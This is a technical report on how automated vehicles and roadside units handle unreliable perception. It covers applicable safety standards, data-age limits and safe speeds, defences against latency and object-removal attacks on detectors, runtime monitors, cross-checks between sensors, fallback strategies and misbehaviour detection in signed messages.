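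*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to find SOTIF triggering conditions and cites researchers who criticise the method mainly for its lack of guidance. *UniSTPA* (2025) describes variants that include security, such as STPA-Sec. The results of STPA depend on what the analysts think of, and the list of causes does not include probabilities.

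### Who is responsible for the camera on the pole?

Suppose a pole camera reports a pedestrian and a connected car brakes. The table lists the standards that might apply to the camera.

| Standard | Subject | Does it cover the pole camera? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in production vehicles | Only how the car handles the camera's message |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of working systems in production vehicles | Only as an input to the car |
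| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on production vehicles | Analysts may consider it, but it is out of scope |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Yes, if its operator applies the standard |
| EN 12675 (Europe), NEMA TS 2 (US) | Traffic-signal controllers | Not the accuracy of its detections |
| ISO 23374-1 | Automated valet parking | Only in a car park |

A carmaker that follows ISO 21448 has to consider what happens if a roadside message is wrong. The vehicle standards do not require the same of whoever builds or runs the roadside camera, which the carmaker usually cannot inspect. *Designing a Roadside Sensor Infrastructure to Support Automated Driving* (2019) treats data quality as a precondition for letting roadside data dictate driving decisions.

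ISO's overview of hazards lists IEC 61508 among the standards for active infrastructure. ISO 26262 derives from this general standard, according to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). IEC 61508 also covers decision-support tools whose errors may affect safety, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). A roadside warning system fits that description.

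At the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, a safety function in frequent use may fail dangerously no more than about once in 100,000 hours. Suppose ten drivers a day depend on a roadside camera to detect a pedestrian. If it misses one pedestrian in 1,000, it fails once every 2,400 hours, about 40 times too often. To meet the limit, it could miss only about one in 42,000. However, the limit is meant for random hardware failures, and the standard relies on careful development to prevent design errors. A camera with certified electronics could therefore still miss people in dark coats.

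Traffic-signal standards focus on preventing signals from giving green to conflicting directions at once. A monitor checks the lamps and, if it detects such a conflict, switches the signal to a safe state, such as flashing lights. If a camera misses a slow walker and the signal doesn't extend the crossing time, the monitor does not react because the lamps still follow a permitted sequence.

ISO 23374-1, published in 2023, comes closest to covering a camera that makes a car brake. It covers automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at the entrance and the car parks itself. The standard allows the sensing and driving functions to sit in the car, in the building or in both. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz received German approval in 2022 for a system at Stuttgart airport in which sensors in the garage monitor the route and guide the car.

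A car park is much easier to control than a street. One operator can be responsible for the whole system, whereas at an intersection a city may own the pole, one company may supply the camera and another the detector, and cars of every make may receive the messages. Cars also move slowly in a car park. With a total delay of 0.45 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car stops within 1.8 metres at 10 km/h, compared with 20 metres at 50 km/h.

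Carmakers can rely less on a roadside camera by using its messages only to add pedestrians to the car's list, never to remove them or justify a higher speed. A false report can still make the car brake when no one is there. If the car brakes only after its own sensors confirm the pedestrian, false reports do less harm, but the car loses the benefit of the camera's view behind vans. To keep that benefit, the carmaker needs evidence of how often the camera is wrong, and currently no road-vehicle standard requires the camera's operator to provide it.

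## Detecting bad perception and falling back safely

A car can tell from the capture time that perception data are late, but it has no equally simple way to tell that the data omit a pedestrian. Engineers therefore combine several checks with a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a driver, for when the system can no longer rely on its perception.

### A maximum data age and the speed it allows

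If every result includes the time when the camera captured the image, the software can reject any result older than a set limit. The latest result keeps getting older while nothing new arrives, so the same check also detects a frozen computer or a lost radio link. In the attack on the Pix2seq detector, each result took about 3.2 s. A car with an age limit of 0.3 s could have started to slow down about 2.9 s before the first delayed result arrived.

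The right limit depends on speed, and it follows from the stopping-distance formula. Someone may step into the road just after the camera captures an image, and the car can't detect them until the next result arrives. By then the old result has reached its maximum age, A. If confirming the person and building brake pressure take another b seconds, the car can stop within a distance d only if

v·(A + b) + v²/2a ≤ d

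Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(a²·(A + b)² + 2·a·d) − a·(A + b)

The table applies this to a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, with b = 0.25 s.

| Maximum data age | Highest safe speed, dry road (7 m/s²) | Highest safe speed, wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 52 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 50 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 44 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 36 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 26 km/h | 25 km/h |
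| 3.2 s | 19 km/h | 18 km/h |

A car can apply the formula continuously and slow down as its data get older. But braking gently from 50 to 26 km/h, at 3 m/s², takes 2.2 s, and until then the car is going too fast for the data it has.

An age check accepts a fresh list even if a pedestrian is missing from it. It also accepts old data with a forged capture time, as in the attack that pairs camera images with the wrong LiDAR scans. If the software timestamps data when sending it, the check misses any earlier delay. A frozen camera can also keep delivering the same image with new timestamps. Comparing consecutive images catches this fault, because sensor noise makes any two genuine images slightly different.

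### Limits on the amount of work

Latency attacks work because processing time rises with the number of objects, so a car can limit the delay by capping how many objects it processes. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts such caps inside the tracker, where the SlowTrack attack builds up its false tracks. The tracker compares a limited number of tracks and detections in each step, with the limit set just above the 99th percentile of normal traffic. If counts such as the number of stored tracks become unusual, it also accepts fewer new tracks. If they stay unusual, it deletes new and weak tracks.

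On a Jetson AGX Orin, the defence cut the tracking time under attack from 139.90 ms to 6.27 ms, compared with 3.27 ms in normal operation. The share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. When the defence did not delete tracks, its fixed limits still cut the tracking time to 12.62 ms, but 79.6% of frames missed the deadline because the pipeline has little time to spare even without an attack.

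The test video contains 12,075 labelled boxes around people. Under attack, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of them and reported 189,508 boxes that matched nobody. The defence removed nearly all the false boxes, but the tracker then missed 12,047 of the real ones. This output was on time but almost empty, so an age check would accept it as fresh, and a planner that relied on it would treat the road as clear.

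The defence is therefore safe only if it also raises an alarm. The fixed limits discarded something in every attacked frame and in 11% of normal frames, so if they keep discarding things for many frames, the car could treat this as a sign of trouble and slow down. The defence did little harm in normal video, adding 147 missed boxes, or 1.2% of the total. But at a more sensitive setting, it deleted every new track and missed 82% of the people in normal video.

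A simpler defence limits the detections passed from the detector to the tracker. In the TrackFlood study, Gu and colleagues tested this with the RT-DETR detector, whose pipeline the attack slowed by only 8%. The limit that removed nearly all of this delay kept only 42% of the detections in unaltered video. It saved less than 2 ms per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres, so the defence did more harm than the attack in this test.

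Where a limit is applied also matters. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that capping the number of boxes that leave non-maximum suppression does not reduce the work of that step. The cap protects only the later steps, and the tracker only partly. An attacker who knows the limit could also try to give false objects higher scores than real ones, so that the software discards real pedestrians. Neither TrackShield nor the TrackFlood defence has been tested against this attack.

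### Training the detector to resist attacks

Developers can instead train a detector on altered images so that it reports fewer false objects. The method in *Can't Slow me Down* concentrates on the background of each image, where attacks create false objects most easily. On a Jetson Orin NX, it raised the processing rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. This cuts the time per frame from 77 to 23 ms, so a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 0.75 metres less while each frame is processed.

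The special training lowers accuracy on every drive. On a dataset of driving scenes, it reduced the YOLOv5s detector's average precision on unaltered images from 50.7 to 34.6. Under three latency attacks, the ordinary detector scored between 4.7 and 7.6, and the specially trained one between 25.1 and 28.8. The training helps a great deal during an attack, but a carmaker would have to accept many more detection errors in ordinary traffic to protect against attacks that nobody has recorded on a public road. With today's loss of accuracy, the training is hard to justify for a car's main detector.

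### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks perception while the car is driving. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods, which can inspect the detector's input, its internal activity or its output. Input checks can find water drops on the lens or unusual noise. Internal checks look for patterns of activity that did not occur in training. Output checks look for contradictions, such as an object that keeps appearing and disappearing.

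Output checks can catch an object-removal attack that starts while a pedestrian is crossing, because a detected person should not suddenly disappear in the middle of the road. If the attack removes her from the first frame, the checks have no earlier detection to compare against. The detector's confidence scores help little because a neural network can be wrong with high confidence, and a missed pedestrian has no score.

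Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that assesses driving conditions instead of single detections. It learns from past errors which combinations of weather, road type, time of day and image contrast make a detector unreliable, and expresses them as human-readable rules. In their tests it improved safety more than other monitors while keeping the system available. Such a monitor can slow a car on a rainy night before the detector misses anyone, but it can't identify a particular missed pedestrian on a clear day.

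False alarms limit how strongly a car can react to a monitor. One common score measures how many bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones. At that threshold, a monitor checking ten good frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row removes the isolated ones but delays the response. Some monitors also run the network several times per image, which adds more delay. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which several monitors performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

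### Cross-checks between sources

The most reliable way to detect an object-removal attack is to compare the video with a source the intruder does not control. This also catches many ordinary misses.

| Second source | What it can add | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera | A slightly different image, in which the detector may find the person | Darkness, glare, or a detector trained on the same data |
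| LiDAR | Shape and distance, even at night | Heavy rain, fog, or a van that blocks both sensors |
| Radar | Distance and speed in the dark and in fog | A weak echo from a person next to a large metal vehicle |
| Another vehicle | A view from the far side of the vans | No connected vehicle nearby, or a false message |
| Roadside unit | A view from above | A compromised cabinet or a badly aimed camera |

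Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares the detections from two similar camera images and treats differences as possible misses. As with the sensors that count near misses, the two sources have to miss different people and run on separate computers. The software also has to correct for any time gap between the images, or it will report false disagreements.

When sources disagree, the car can brake gently while it waits for confirmation. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h and only the LiDAR reports a person 30 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² for half a second and then fully at 7 m/s² once the camera confirms the report, it stops 12.5 metres short of the person. If it holds its speed for that half second before braking fully, it stops 9.3 metres short. A false report slows the car by only about 5 km/h.

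### Slowing, stopping and handing over

The simplest recovery would be to switch to a controller that does not use the faulty perception. Ferreira and colleagues note that this is difficult for cars because simple sensors cannot identify pedestrians. Designers therefore often choose between emergency braking, which may be unsafe on a motorway, and handing over to the driver, which is hazardous when the driver must react quickly. The UN regulation for automated lane keeping gives the driver ten seconds to take over. At 50 km/h the car travels 139 metres in that time, so it still needs some working perception or has to slow down while it waits.

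Slowing is usually the best first step because a false alarm does little harm. When the data are late, the age formula gives a suitable speed. When the data are fresh but may be missing pedestrians, the formula does not apply, and the car has to rely on a second source or stop. The system also has to detect the problem and respond within the fault-tolerant time interval.

A safe stop can prevent a collision but block the road. Waymo's driverless cars have caused such blockages, whatever made them stop. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman stuck behind two of them at an intersection for 50 minutes before she called the police. One cause can also stop several cars at once, as when streets in San Francisco flooded in November 2026, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).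 Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports on a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services, although Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving.

If a car's perception is unreliable but radar or another independent sensor can still detect nearby obstacles, the car should drive slowly to a place where it does not block traffic before it stops. Stopping immediately can delay an ambulance, which can be fatal, or leave the car in danger on a level crossing or just beyond a bend. An attacker can also trigger such a stop on purpose.

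If only the roadside data are doubtful, the car can ignore them and drive as it would at an intersection without an RSU. In *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal propose a design that limits the harm in advance. An outside hazard report can only put the car into a cautious state, in which it slows gently and avoids unnecessary lane changes. Emergency braking still requires confirmation from the car's own sensors. A false report therefore causes some delay, and if a hazard goes unreported, the car is as safe as it would be without the messages.

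In one example, a car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway when its sensors detect a hazard 150 metres ahead. It has 4.2 s until impact and must brake at 4.3 m/s² to stop in time. If the car has slowed to 90 km/h in response to an earlier report, it has 6 s and needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s². Slowing from 130 to 90 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 170 metres, so the car must receive the report at least 320 metres before the hazard.

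The design has a weakness in town. The car returns to normal driving if it comes within its own sensor range of the reported hazard and detects nothing. On an open motorway this suggests a false report, but the car would also detect nothing while the woman was hidden between the vans, and it would speed up as it approached her. In streets with parked vehicles, it should stay slow until its sensors have a clear view of the reported spot or it has passed.

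### Why "no data" must differ from "clear"

A roadside unit needs to report at least three states for each part of a crossing: "occupied", "clear" and "unknown". Receivers should treat a missing message or an empty list of detected objects as "unknown", because either may result from a failed detector or a camera that does not cover the area.

Before it sends "clear", the RSU should confirm that working sensors cover the whole area, that their data are fresh and that independent sources agree. A "clear" message also expires quickly. If the camera shows nobody within 3 metres of the lane, someone walking at 1.4 m/s could reach the lane 2.1 s after capture, and someone running at 4 m/s could reach it after 0.75 s. The message therefore no longer rules out a runner once 0.75 s have passed since capture, and a car that takes longer than that to reach the crossing needs a newer message.

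| Information in the message | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|
| Capture time of the oldest data used | Calculate the age and reject stale data |
| Area the sensors currently cover | Treat everything outside it as unknown |
| Confidence for each reported person | Slow for a weak detection and brake for a confirmed one |
| Estimated miss rate for the area in present conditions | Decide whether an empty list means anything |
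| Health status, such as "normal", "degraded" or "failed" | Ignore the source or rely on it less |

Existing message formats provide some of this information. The signal phase and timing message (SPaT) has status codes for a failed signal and for having no valid data. The European Collective Perception Message can carry measurement times and confidence values for objects and describe the area the sensors cover. Confidence values for listed objects don't help with people missing from the list, so the miss rate for the area matters more for an all-clear.

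A computer can report a "normal" health status because its programs are running, even while dirt covers half the camera lens. A better test is to check regularly that the detector still finds a fixed object in the camera's view. This catches a moved or dirty camera, but not an attack that removes only people from the detector's results. An attacker may also compromise the software that sets the health status, so a separate device should monitor it.

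### Signed messages and misbehaviour detection

A signed message can still be false, because the signature confirms only who sent it and that nobody has changed it since. If the signature also covers the sending time, the receiver can reject a replayed message. Signing each image inside the camera would protect the video on its way to the computer, but it would not stop an intruder who controls the camera or the detector.

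Misbehaviour detection looks for false content in correctly signed messages. A receiver can check whether a reported road user moves in a physically possible way. If a car's reported position jumps by 15 metres between two messages 0.1 s apart, the car would have to be travelling at 540 km/h. The receiver can also compare reports with its own sensors, and send evidence of a contradiction to an authority that can withdraw the sender's certificate.

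These checks work much better for invented objects than for omitted ones, because a missing pedestrian produces no implausible movement to detect. Another vehicle can notice the omission only if its own sensors detect the pedestrian within the area that the RSU claims to cover. Even then, either source may be at fault, so the authority needs several independent reports before it acts. Withdrawing a certificate and informing every vehicle can keep a compromised RSU from continuing to mislead drivers for weeks, but it takes far longer than the few seconds in which a pedestrian crosses. To protect that pedestrian, the car has to slow down as soon as sources disagree.

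### No defence proven from end to end

The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues found no defence against latency attacks that had been shown to work end to end. They count a defence as tested end to end only if the test runs an attack through at least two different processing stages and measures both the computation used and the final outcome, such as collisions. Each defence they reviewed protects one stage and leaves others exposed.

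TrackShield came closest, with measurements of the whole pipeline's delay and missed deadlines, but its limits cover only the matching of detections to tracks. With a tracker that also compares people's appearance, it reduced the tracking time under attack only from 26.65 s to 10.94 s. About 10.85 s of the remaining time went on the appearance step, which runs before the limits apply. In another study that the survey cites, common defences in a chain of several models either made the system process far less data or forced it to discard 96.7% of the data.

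Separate time limits for each stage are not enough either. Five stages that each finish within 60 ms can take 300 ms together, which is all the time left for perception in the example of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The planner therefore has to check the age of the data it receives, even if the earlier stages have their own limits. A full test would run the attack with these checks and the fallback switched on, and count blocked roads as well as collisions.
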